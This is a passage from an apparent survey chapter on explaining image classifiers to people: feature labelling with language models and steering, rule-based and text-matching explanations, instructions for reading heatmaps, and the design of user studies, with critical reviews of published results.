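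Suppose a robin's breast has a similarity score of 8.0 to a prototype. Changing the hue lowers the score to 3.0, while changing the texture lowers it only to 7.6 and changing the shape to 7.1. The hue change causes by far the largest drop, so the caption can state that the breast and the prototype match mainly in colour. The caption's precision depends on the edits. If the new hue covers the whole photograph, the leaves change colour too and may cause part of the drop.

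### Labels from a language model

A sparse autoencoder can yield thousands of features, too many for people to name by hand. The usual shortcut is to show a language model the images that activate a feature most and ask what they have in common. But the model sees the same incidental details in these images as a human viewer would. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that a model labelled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", though the feature seems to respond to the branches.

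Their alternative replaces the photographs with a plain white image, which they give to models that combine an image network with a language model. While the image network processes the image, they add the feature's direction to the activations at every position, which is called steering. They then ask the language model to describe the image. For the same feature, with no bird in the image, it described a "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries".

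Top images show what makes a feature active, while steering shows what the language model outputs when someone activates the feature artificially. Ferrando and colleagues found that labels from top images scored better on most of their measures when they resembled the labels from steering. Agreement between the two labels is therefore a useful sign that a label is right.

They also combined the two by steering the model while it processed the top images. To score the labels, they used an image generator to make pictures from each one. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. The last two columns of the table cover 300 features for which steering and top images produced labels of very different quality. These columns show how often a feature that steering had linked to a background received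 a label about an animal.

| Label written from | AUROC, Gemma 3 | AUROC, InternVL3 | Animal labels, Gemma 3 | Animal labels, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.675 | 0.655 | – | – |
| Top images, inactive areas masked | 0.723 | 0.768 | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| Top images with heatmap overlay | 0.791 | 0.775 | 47.7% | 41.7% |
| Masked images + steering | 0.788 | 0.823 | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Overlaid images + steering | 0.838 | 0.833 | 38.6% | 39.0% |

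Steering alone produced the weakest labels overall, but adding it to top images improved the score every time. The figure of 47.7 per cent is doubtful, because the paper gives the count as 125, which is 41.7 per cent of 300. Ferrando and colleagues also picked these features because the methods differed greatly on them, so animal labels are probably much rarer among features in general.

The largest difference in the last two columns is between masks and overlays. With an overlay, the bird remains visible and often ends up in the label even though the heatmap marks the branches. Masking the bird prevents most of these mistakes. Yet labels from overlaid images have the higher AUROC, which suggests that AUROC is a poor test of these labels. If a generator draws "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", the picture will contain branches and activate the feature, so the label will score well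 despite naming the bird. A stricter test would include images of birds without branches and branches without birds.

### Matching text to the features behind an answer

These labels describe what a unit responds to, but a viewer may want to know why the classifier labelled a particular photograph as it did. One way to answer in words is to find the description that best fits the photograph. This can be done with CLIP, which SketchXplain also uses to compare pictures with text. For a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", this approach returned "cushions". The cushions filled much of the picture, but nothing suggests that they were the reason for the label.

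Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, try to correct this with a method called TEXTER, which returned "whisker spots" for the same cat. It works as follows:

1. Find the six units that contributed most to the answer, usually sparse-autoencoder features.
2. Generate an image that activates these six units strongly. This is a feature visualization for several units at once.
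3. Translate the classifier's activations for the generated image into CLIP's format.
4. Choose the closest descriptions from a list of 130. One language model writes 100 of these from the name of the class alone, and another writes 30 after also seeing the photograph.

The cushions don't appear in the label because the comparison no longer uses the photograph. But the method depends on the generated image being faithful, and Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualizations can activate a class output through different units than photographs do. Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether classifiers give the generated image the original label. For one network, ViT, this happened 99 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and 11 per cent without it. Even when the labels match, though, the classifier may have assigned them for different reasons.

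The list of descriptions is a more serious limitation because both language models are given the predicted class. For "robin", the list will be full of things people associate with robins. If the classifier relies on a watermark that isn't on the list, TEXTER will still return the closest of the 130 descriptions, perhaps "reddish breast". Some of its published answers aren't visible features, so a viewer can't check a new photograph for them. TEXTER explained one "box turtle" label with "burrowing behavior" and the evidence for "water snake" in another picture with "venomous look".

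In the main comparison, Yamauchi and colleagues scored the descriptions by how well they matched the generated images. For the network ResNet-50, the average similarity was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for the method that uses the whole photograph, and 0.205 for random descriptions. This measure favors TEXTER, which chooses its descriptions by their similarity to the same images. The result shows that the matching step works, but it is weak evidence that the words describe what the classifier used.

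### Expert rules with pictures of what is missing

Instead of choosing from a list of phrases, the producer can ask experts to write the explanations in advance. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) does this with FLUENT, which imitates how an entomologist might explain a bee to a beginner. She would give a rule, point to the features this bee has, and use photographs of other bees to show the features it lacks. The paper's rules for three groups of bees use four concepts.

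| Group | Must be present | Must be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Bumble bee | Fuzzy body | Dense hair on the hind legs |
| Hairy leg bee | Fuzzy body, dense hair on the hind legs | – |
| Green metallic sweat bee | Green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs | Fuzzy body, dense hair on the hind legs |

FLUENT produces an explanation in five steps:

1. The classifier labels the photograph. A separate predictor for each concept decides whether that concept is present.
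2. FLUENT scores every rule against these answers, allowing for how often the classifier and the predictors make mistakes.
3. It displays the rule with the highest score, along with a confidence, which is that rule's share of the total.
4. For each feature that should be present, it blacks out one patch of the photograph at a time and highlights the patch whose loss leaves the concept predictor with the lowest score.
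5. For each feature that should be absent, it finds the most similar reference photograph that has the feature, and highlights the feature there.

The last step explains the absence of a feature better than a caption alone could. A beginner who reads "no dense hair on the hind legs" may not know how much hair counts as dense, but a photograph of a bee with hairy legs shows her. When a rule requires either of two features, FLUENT highlights both, so the viewer needs the word "or" to know that one is enough.

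For a rule that joins its conditions with "and", the score is

*w* = P(classifier's answer | rule's class) × Π P(prediction | required state) P(required state),

where the product runs over the concepts in the rule. For a rule with "or", FLUENT adds up the scores of all the combinations that satisfy it.

Suppose the classifier answers "bumble bee", but the predictors detect both a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. Each predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, and each concept is present in half of all photographs. The classifier gives the answer "bumble bee" for 90 per cent of bumble bees and 20 per cent of hairy leg bees. The two scores are then

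bumble bee: 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.5) × (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.020

hairy leg bee: 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.5) × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.041.

The score for the sweat bee is close to 0, so FLUENT displays the rule for hairy leg bees with a confidence of 0.67, next to the classifier's unchanged answer, "bumble bee". The viewer sees an explanation for an answer the classifier didn't give.

This can happen often. With one of the 12 pretrained networks that Mirhaji and colleagues tested, the classifier labelled 99.7 per cent of 600 bee photographs correctly, but the chosen rule belonged to the right group for only 85.8 per cent. The rule and the label must have disagreed on at least 13.9 per cent of the photographs, although the average confidence was 0.967. Across all 12 networks, the rules were 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the classifier. The score also tends to favour shorter rules, which puts the sweat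 bee's four-condition rule at a disadvantage.

Even when the rule and the label agree, the classifier may have chosen the label for a different reason. Mirhaji and colleagues state that FLUENT interprets a photograph by the criteria of the field and does not reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision. The only information the scoring takes from the classifier is its answer and a record of its past mistakes, and the highlights come from the concept predictors. If the classifier recognised bumble bees by the flowers they visit, FLUENT could still display "fuzzy body", which is a good reason for the label, and highlight the fuzz. FLUENT therefore suits a beginner who wants to learn about bees better than a developer who wants to find a fault in the classifier.

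The experiments don't yet show how well it would teach her, because Mirhaji and colleagues have not run a user study. Nobody checked which features were visible in each bee photograph, so every green metallic sweat bee counted as carrying pollen, whether or not the picture showed any. All 600 test photographs were also among those used to estimate the classifier's error rates.

### Labels that are too broad, too narrow or too numerous

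A description can be close to the right feature and still lead to wrong predictions. If the robin classifier responds only to orange-red, "red breast" is too broad, and a viewer will wrongly expect it to classify a crimson bird as a robin. Rabold and colleagues' tower rules were too broad in the same way. If the classifier responds to any warm colour on the front of a bird, "red breast" is too narrow, and the viewer will be surprised when it classifies a yellow-breasted bird as a robin.

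Common scores may not show whether a label is too narrow or too broad. For one of their measures, Ferrando and colleagues have another network mark the area of an image that fits the label. They then divide the overlap between this area and the feature's active area by the total area the two cover. If a feature is active in 40 patches of a photograph, a label that fits only 10 of them scores 10/40, or 0.25. A label that fits all 40 and 120 others scores 40/160, which is also 0.25. The average scores in their main experiment were between 0.20 and 0.23, so many labels probably missed part of the active area, covered too much outside it, or both.

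The producer can check whether a label is too broad by looking for images that fit it but leave the class output or activation low. They can check whether it is too narrow by looking for images that raise the output or activation without fitting the label. The test with generated pictures only detects labels that are too broad. If a unit responds to anything red, pictures generated from the label "robin's breast" will all activate it, and the label will score very well even though it is too narrow.

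Some features may have no adequate short name. Ferrando and colleagues discarded features whose best label scored below a minimum, which left about 5,000 of 7,690. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, pictures helped an AI model more than descriptions of the same pictures. When no phrase fits, the producer can write "the pattern marked here" and use the images to show the feature.

An explanation can also use too many labels, even if they are all accurate. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) reports that explanations became much less useful to people when they used more than 32 concepts, while existing methods often used hundreds. FLUENT's longest bee rule uses four concepts. A producer with 5,000 labelled features therefore has to choose a few.

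### Asking one model to classify and explain

Many recent AI models accept both pictures and text, so a user can ask one to label a photograph and give its reasons. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. Each model was given one or five labelled pictures from each of two to four classes, then had to classify a new picture. The classes included flowers, pets and textures. In some trials the model gave only a label, while in others it also had to write a short explanation, list the visible features, build if-then rules, or express its reasoning in description logic, a formal language for defining classes.

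Average accuracy fell from 93.8 per cent when the models gave only a label to 90.1 per cent when they also gave an explanation in description logic. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting, but most of the fall came from one model. Qwen3 VL 8B dropped from 95.1 to 83.0 per cent, while the average for the other three fell by less than 1 point. Asking for a short explanation in ordinary language lowered average accuracy by only about 0.2 points. These results are stronger evidence that a demanding format can make some models less accurate than that explaining does so in general.

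A correct label did not guarantee a correct explanation. In preliminary tests, a model could name the right species of flower but give the wrong number of petals. In the main experiment, another AI model rated the explanations on nine qualities, including whether what they described was visible in the picture. Of these qualities, naming features that distinguish the class from the other options was most consistently associated with a correct label.

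None of the nine ratings measures whether the model used the features it named, so the producer should treat the model's words as one more guess to test by editing the photograph.

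## Telling the viewer how to read the explanation

A producer who labels a heatmap "reddish breast" names the feature, but the viewer may still not know what the yellow patches mean, or whether the classifier ever outputs "robin" for an image without a red breast. The producer can add instructions that explain how to find the feature in the pictures and how far the finding extends. Instructions are a kind of stage setting, in Elgin's sense, that leaves the pictures unchanged.

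### What an instruction can cover

The simplest guide for the viewer is a colour legend. For a Grad-CAM map of the robin, it could read: "Yellow: raised the score for 'robin' most in this picture. Blue: did not raise it, and may have lowered it." Without "and may have lowered it", a viewer would probably think the classifier had ignored the blue areas. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment with heatmaps on time series, where the legend used words, from low to high importance, because numbers would have meant nothing for the task.

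Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) say in *See What I Mean?* that viewers need to know display conventions, such as the meaning of a colour scale, to understand an explanation. They showed 455 people heatmaps in three colour scales and asked whether the classifier's answers were correct. Participants were right only 51.4 per cent of the time, yet their average confidence was 73 per cent. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the scales, and the experiment didn't test whether a better legend would help. Since 55 participants reported colour blindness, it seems wise to print a strip of the actual colours and not rely on words like "red".

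The producer can ask the viewer to look for what all the pictures in a row share, "including the background". Without those words, most people would compare only the birds. If there is a second row of low-activating photographs, the viewer can then check that the shared feature is missing there.

A tutorial lets viewers practise on other explanations first. It could show a heatmap that marks the road under a lorry, with a bad reading ("it recognises lorries by their wheels") and a good one ("it may rely on the road"). Researchers often give tutorials before their experiments. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) describes a tutorial on the basics of image classification and saliency maps, and *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes one given to 200 people, who then had to work out which object a heatmap pointed to. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024),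 participants also received three criteria for judging the maps and had to pass a test with four easy maps. The time-series experiment excluded people who failed a comprehension check twice, and showed the others the AI's actual answer after each practice prediction.

All participants in each of these experiments got the same preparation, as in SketchXplain, so the results don't show how much it helped. They may also overstate how well people read a heatmap without any training.

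The producer can also warn viewers that the classifier may not use human criteria. This warning alone only gives viewers a reason to doubt their first guess. It is more useful if it also names other features they should consider, such as the background, a watermark or the lighting.

Finally, a statement of scope tells viewers which images the explanation covers. It may concern:

- **This image:** "The map shows which areas raised the score in this photograph. Other areas may matter in other photographs."
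- **This class:** "These pictures are typical of the images that the classifier labels 'robin'. It also gives this label to some images that look different."
- **This training population:** "The classifier learned from photographs of adult birds. We don't know how it treats young robins, which have no red breast."

Mann doubts that even several examples can convey how a classifier recognises a large and varied class such as "animal". The producer should specify which part of such a class the pictures represent.

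### A weak and a strong instruction for the robin

Suppose the explanation consists of the original robin picture and the two edited versions from "Adding a contrast". In picture A the robin's breast is grey, and the classifier labels the picture "flycatcher". Picture B has snow instead of leaves. White lines mark the edited areas. A weak instruction would be: "These pictures show why the classifier answers 'robin'. Look carefully at the marked areas."

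A strong one, with invented test results, could read:

> The classifier may not recognise robins the way you do. Its answer and its score for "robin" are printed under each picture. The white lines, which we added after the classifier had scored the pictures, show where we edited the photograph. Compare A and B with the original, looking for everything that changed, including colours and background, and how far the score moved. Anything that stayed the same cannot explain a change in the score. We repeated edit A on 200 photographs of adult birds that the classifier had labelled "robin", and its answer changed for 160 of them. We have not tested young birds.

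The weak instruction leaves all the readings in the table open.

| Wrong reading | Why the strong instruction rules it out |
|---|---|
| The score fell in A because of the shape of the breast | The shape is the same in A and the original |
| The leaves matter a great deal in this photograph | They are gone in B, and the score fell by only 0.3 |
| The classifier responded to the white lines | It never saw them |
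| The classifier never answers "robin" without a red breast | Its answer stayed the same for 40 of the 200 photographs |
| The explanation also holds for young robins | Nobody has tested them |

But no instruction can make up for a missing picture, such as one of a robin with a yellow breast. The strong instruction is also long, so some viewers will skip it.

### A warning about too much similarity

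In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) examined how people respond to such a warning. They showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's decision, "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Participants first judged whether the decision was correct. They then saw five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way, and rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

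Three features were relevant to the danger: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced and what they were doing. The background was irrelevant, because all the photographs came from a railway testing facility and their backgrounds differed only superficially. For each of these four features, either all five images matched the original photograph or only two or three did. The researchers used all 16 combinations, in 128 trials per participant. Five images that all repeat the background suggest that the AI relies on it and might fail somewhere else.

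Before the experiment, participants watched a five-and-a-half-minute video that explained where the five images came from. It used the example of recognising a dog to show that such images can match well, be too different, be too similar or not suit the decision. It warned that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images. Participants who applied the warning should have given lower ratings when the background repeated.

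| Feature | Average rating, same in all five images | Average rating, varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants reasonably preferred images that matched in the relevant features. They also rated repeated backgrounds slightly higher than varied ones, which was the wrong direction, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.10). Of the 59 participants, 14 rated repeated backgrounds at least 5 points higher, 5 rated varied backgrounds higher by at least that much, and the other 40 showed no difference of that size.

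When the distance varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same (*p* = 0.01). Müller and Klausing conclude that people don't mind when an AI uses irrelevant features as well as relevant ones, and even reward it for using them instead. The second claim goes a little too far, because the preference for repeated backgrounds was significant only in combinations where the person's action also matched. The clearest sign of a shortcut is when the background is the only one of the four features that all five images share with the original, and in that case the repeated background made no significant difference.

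Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have replaced the hard question of whether the AI used the background with the easier one of whether the background matters for danger, and ignored the background because it doesn't. Alternatively, the repeated background may have looked like good explaining, since people often keep unimportant details constant to make a difference stand out.

The warning may also have been too general. Participants had to work out that similarity is good for distance and bad for background. The rating question wasn't about which features the AI used, so some participants may have noticed the repeated background without lowering their rating. Because everyone watched the video, we can't tell whether ratings would have been even less critical without it.

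### Experiments that vary the instruction

Few experiments seem to keep an explanation fixed and change only what people learn about reading it. The clearest positive result is for explanations in words. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI system predicted that he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactual explanations, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. They then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend that he buy one.

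The explanations made people more willing to recommend such changes, as if the plant would cause a higher salary. In the second experiment, with 271 participants in six groups, half of the groups also saw a note saying that the AI learns correlations and that its explanations are not about what causes higher salaries. Among people who read the explanations, the note made them significantly less willing to recommend the changes (*p* = 0.01), bringing them to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. It didn't significantly change how well they thought each factor predicted salary, so it seems to have corrected the misreading without making them doubt the rest of the explanation.

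This note differed from the railway video in two ways that may matter. It stated the exact conclusion people should not draw, and participants saw it again before answering the questions. The railway participants heard a general warning once, before more than an hour of trials. A producer could therefore put general advice in a tutorial and repeat the most important warning beside each picture, though nobody has compared these arrangements directly.

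With images, general education about AI has been less successful. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) asked 410 people to pick edible mushrooms with the help of a classifier. Half saw its answers explained with a Grad-CAM heatmap and similar photographs. Half of each group was also told how the AI worked. The explanations improved people's decisions, but the researchers found no effect of the extra information.

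That information covered AI in general, not how to read a heatmap. According to *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, all participants also received notes on the parts of the app they were using, so the experiment didn't test the value of such notes. The team dropped the general information from its next study, at an arts festival. Most visitors who saw explanations there said they had mainly looked at the similar photographs.

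Conversation is another way to give instructions. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divided 60 people into three equal groups that saw the same kinds of explanation for image classifiers, including Grad-CAM. One group could question EMCEE, a model trained to discuss such explanations, another could question an ordinary model, and the third read about the explanations on their own. The EMCEE group improved most in understanding the explanations and in using them to choose the best classifier. EMCEE also gave more accurate answers than the ordinary model, so the quality of the instruction probably matters. Because each person had a different conversation, it is unclear which advice helped.

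None of these experiments tested the effect of adding a colour legend, a statement of scope or a warning about human criteria to an image explanation. There are good reasons to include all three, but these recommendations have not yet been tested directly.

### When the instruction supplies the answer

If the producer writes, "Notice that the classifier changes its answer when the red breast turns grey, so it relies on the colour," a viewer can name the feature without looking at the pictures. She is unlikely to notice if the sentence is wrong, because she will look for the breast and find it.

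Studies that add text to a picture are hard to interpret. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people various explanation graphics with and without text that an AI model generated from the graphic. With the text, participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust 0.26 points higher. People who had seen the fewest such graphics before gained the most. But no group saw the text alone, so participants may have understood the text and learned nothing from the graphic. The ratings also don't measure whether participants understood correctly.

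Instructions can influence judgements of quality too. In the MorphoSHAP study, Prabhakaran and colleagues told participants to prefer explanations whose highlighted regions were not too broad to be informative. This criterion may have favoured MorphoSHAP's sharply bounded regions over Grad-CAM's diffuse ones.

The producer can check an instruction by asking whether it would still make sense if the classifier relied on a different feature. If it relied on the leaves instead of the breast, the strong instruction for the robin would need new numbers but no new wording, whereas the sentence about the red breast would have to be removed.

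More specific instructions are easier to follow, but they cover fewer cases. Müller and Klausing doubt that just telling people that repeated backgrounds are a bad sign would fully solve the problem. With a real classifier, the most obvious thing the images share might be a rural setting or sunny weather, which a viewer who has learned to look for identical backgrounds would miss.

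## Testing whether viewers find the feature

A producer who already knows that the classifier relies on breast colour can't easily judge whether the explanation makes this clear. They have to show it to people who don't know, then give them a test they would fail if they had picked up the wrong feature.

### A test for the robin explanation

The test could go as follows:

1. Write down the intended feature and its likeliest rival before anyone sees the explanation. Here these are breast colour and foliage. To find the rival, the producer can show the pictures to a few people and note their most common wrong guess.
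2. Prepare pairs of new images. In half of the pairs the two features agree, because one picture has a red breast and foliage and the other has neither. In the other half they conflict, because one picture has a red breast on snow and the other a grey breast among leaves. Run every picture through the classifier and use its scores as the answer key.
3. Divide the viewers into groups at random. One group sees the explanation, and another sees the same photographs without the cue. Call the class "A" instead of "robin", so that nobody can answer from what they know about birds.
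4. Put the explanation away and ask which picture in each pair the classifier scored higher for class A.
5. Ask the viewers to describe the feature in their own words. This comes last because the question might prompt them to look for something new.
6. Compare the groups, counting agreeing and conflicting pairs separately.

Suppose one viewer gets 27 of 40 pairs right. Someone who guessed would do at least that well only about 2 per cent of the time (a one-sided binomial test), so she has probably learned something. But she was right on all 20 agreeing pairs and on only 7 of the 20 conflicting ones. If she had learned the breast colour, the conflicting pairs would have been no harder than the others. In the other 13 conflicting pairs she chose the picture with the leaves, so she seems to have learned mainly the leaves, which her total alone doesn't show.

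Thirteen out of 20 isn't conclusive, since a viewer guessing at random would choose the foliage at least that often about 13 per cent of the time. She may have noticed both features and guessed when they disagreed. If she had chosen the foliage in 26 of 40 conflicting pairs, the same proportion, the probability of doing so by guessing would be 4 per cent. This is a reason to use more conflicting pairs than agreeing ones. A few agreeing pairs are still useful, because a viewer who gets those wrong has probably misunderstood the task.

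The table shows invented results for two groups.

| Group | Agreeing pairs | Conflicting pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs without the cue | 95% | 35% | 65% |
| Photographs with a grey-breasted version beside them | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

A survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines an explanation's utility as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

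The contrast has a utility of 22.5 percentage points over all pairs and 45 points over the conflicting ones. If the producer tested only agreeing pairs, the utility would be 0, and the producer would conclude that the contrast was useless.

Conflicting pairs rule out only the rival the producer thought of. A viewer who believes the classifier looks for red anywhere on the bird would also do well on this test. Her description may reveal the mistake, and the producer can then add pairs that contrast a red breast with a red wing.

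### Predicting what a classifier will answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a similar design to test heatmaps. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times.

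Some participants saw the first five images with heatmaps made with one of six methods, and others saw no heatmaps. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out to the eye, made by software that did not use the classifier. This group is useful because any extra picture, even an uninformative one, may make people pay more attention.

Participants did not see heatmaps while predicting the classifier's answers. Colin and colleagues point out that a heatmap could encode the answer, which would let participants predict perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works. Participants could look back at the earlier images so that the test didn't depend on memory.

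The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | No heatmap | Control maps | Best heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (plain gradients) |

The first classifier told huskies from wolves by whether the background was grass or snow. It had mislabelled half of the pictures that participants saw, so someone who went by the animal would predict its answers no better than by guessing. These mislabelled pictures serve the same purpose as the conflicting pairs. Three of the six heatmap methods significantly helped participants predict this classifier's answers. Three also helped with the leaves, where the useful features were details such as the veins and the edge, but none helped with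 the foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed with the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. A map that marks the snow is enough to show that the husky classifier relies on it. But if the maps for both foxes mark the ears, a viewer still doesn't know which property of the ears counts. To test this, the researchers measured how alike the marked regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike. This fits the robin example, where a heatmap leaves open which property of the breast matters. But the three tasks also differed in other ways, so similarity may not have been the cause.

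A standard measure of faithfulness records how far the class output falls as software deletes the most important pixels. It did not predict which heatmaps helped people, so a good score on such a measure can't replace a test with viewers. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence is weak. The control group did slightly better on the leaves than the group without heatmaps, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two groups on any task.

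Later researchers have adapted the design. *VisionLogic* (2025), a paper on a concept-based method, describes training rounds of 5, 10 and 15 images. The last test image in each round was one of the earlier pictures that participants could look back at, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong. The experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* varied the overlap, from 100 per cent down to 55, between the heatmap and the part of a time series that decided the answer. A producer could likewise show one group an outline round the wrong part of the robin. If that group predicts the classifier's answers as well as the others do, the viewers weren't relying on the outline.

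### Judging whether the classifier is right

Many experiments test whether an explanation helps people notice the classifier's mistakes. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 such studies with 50 participants each. They compared Grad-CAM with three methods that build the explanation into the classifier: BagNet, which produces heatmaps, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match parts of an image to learned prototypes.

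In one task, participants saw a single answer from the classifier with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct answers, but also 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. With the other three methods, they accepted between 53.6 and 62.8 per cent of the wrong answers. An explanation can evidently convince people without helping them much to tell whether the classifier is right.

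Another task was meant to reduce this tendency to agree. Participants saw four possible answers for the same bird, each with its own explanation but without the species name, and tried to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM explanations, they chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4 per cent when it was wrong. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

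Poor results on these tasks don't show that viewers missed the intended feature. Someone may know that the classifier relies on a reddish breast and still be unable to tell whether a bird is a robin or a red-breasted flycatcher. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four answers the classifier had given, which comes closer to testing whether they found the feature. But the explanations stayed on the screen, and BagNet's answer is always the class with the most evidence, so participants could have been right every time by picking the reddest of the four maps, without identifying any feature. They picked the right answer about half the time when the classifier was correct and 30 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

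Viewers' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.3 percentage points for Grad-CAM in the task with four answers. If the scores in two groups of 50 vary that much, the group averages have to differ by about 13 points for the difference to be statistically significant. A producer who tests a new caption on ten colleagues will therefore learn little from their average score, but their descriptions may still reveal a common misreading.

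*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the framework for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, and for presenting prototypes differently from how the classifier uses them. But the framework has been useful to Ramaswamy and colleagues, who built on it for the studies on which they based their limit of 32 concepts per explanation.

### Predicting where a unit responds

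Researchers can test an explanation of a unit by asking viewers to predict which of two pictures activates the unit more. Borowski and colleagues used this task to compare photographs with feature visualizations. Zimmermann and colleagues made it stricter by using two copies of the same photograph with different parts covered. This version resembles a test with conflicting pairs, because viewers need to know more than which object activates the unit.

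In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and Goetschalckx (2026) asked people where in a new image a unit would respond. In a separate task, people described what the unit represented. The researchers analysed 13,400 answers from 377 participants about six vision models. People found the units of general-purpose models such as DINOv3 and SigLIP harder to understand than those of ordinary classifiers of the same size. The models ranked similarly on both tasks.

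This agreement suggests that either task could be used to compare whole models, but not necessarily to judge a single explanation. For example, a viewer can point to the robin's breast in every new photograph but describe the feature as "feathers" when the unit responds to colour.

### Matching concepts and comparing descriptions

The user study in *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combined matching with free descriptions. The paper's method asks a language model for visual attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak", finds these in images and estimates how much each contributes to the classifier's answer. The study compared this method with two earlier ones, ACE and MCD. The 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and were asked to find the same concept among five candidates, each represented by ten example images. They also decided whether each candidate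 was recognisable and, if so, described it in one or two words.

| Result | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 72.1% | 58.5% | 34.3% |
| Concepts that people recognised | 70.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

ConEx did significantly better than both other methods on all four measures. Its absolute results are harder to judge, because participants could pick up to three of the five candidates and the paper doesn't explain how multiple picks were scored. If one right pick was enough, always picking three at random would score 60 per cent. If only single picks counted, guessing would score 20 per cent. The paper describes no group that worked without explanations. It also reports 300 test samples, although ten for each combination of five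 classes and three methods would make 150.

A participant can match a highlighted beak with ten pictures of beaks without knowing anything about the classifier. Her success shows that the concept is recognisable, which is one of Mann's requirements for an exemplar, but not that she could predict how the classifier will label a bird with a different beak. The attributes also came from a language model given the name of the class, so it is unsurprising that people had words for them.

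Elisha and colleagues compared the descriptions by turning each into a list of numbers, based on which words tend to occur together, and measuring how similar the lists were. This method correctly treats "red breast" and "orange chest" as similar, but it may also treat "red breast" and "grey breast" as similar, because people use "red" and "grey" in similar sentences. For a test of breast colour, a person should read the descriptions and sort them by the feature they name.

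Two people should do the sorting independently, and the producer can check their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If both sorters assign 80 per cent of the descriptions to "breast" and 20 per cent to "leaves", they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends κ for checking whether different people interpret an explanation in the same way.

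If viewers disagree about what the pictures show, the explanation is unclear. Agreement is less informative, because every viewer might write "red breast" even if the classifier relies on the leaves.

### Ratings of clarity and trust

Elisha and colleagues also asked people to rate sets of ConEx concepts from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for clarity and 8.5 for how well the concepts fitted the class. People didn't rate the other two methods, so these scores can't be compared across methods. A list of attributes that describes a robin well could also score high for fit even if the classifier relies on other features.

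People's ratings of their own understanding depend on how well they think they have done. Participants in the HIVE studies rated their understanding of the method at an average of 3.7 out of 5 after reading about it and 3.8 after the task. The average fell to 3.5 after they learned their scores. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

Ratings can still show whether people would want to use an explanation or find it tiring. But as in the FaCT study, they don't show whether the raters had the right feature in mind. The table compares ratings with the other measures.

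| Measure | What a good result supports | How viewers can do well without finding the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answer | Viewers can anticipate it on images like those in the test | A rival feature gives the same answers |
| Predicting a unit's activation | Viewers know roughly what the unit responds to | The main object is more visible in one picture |
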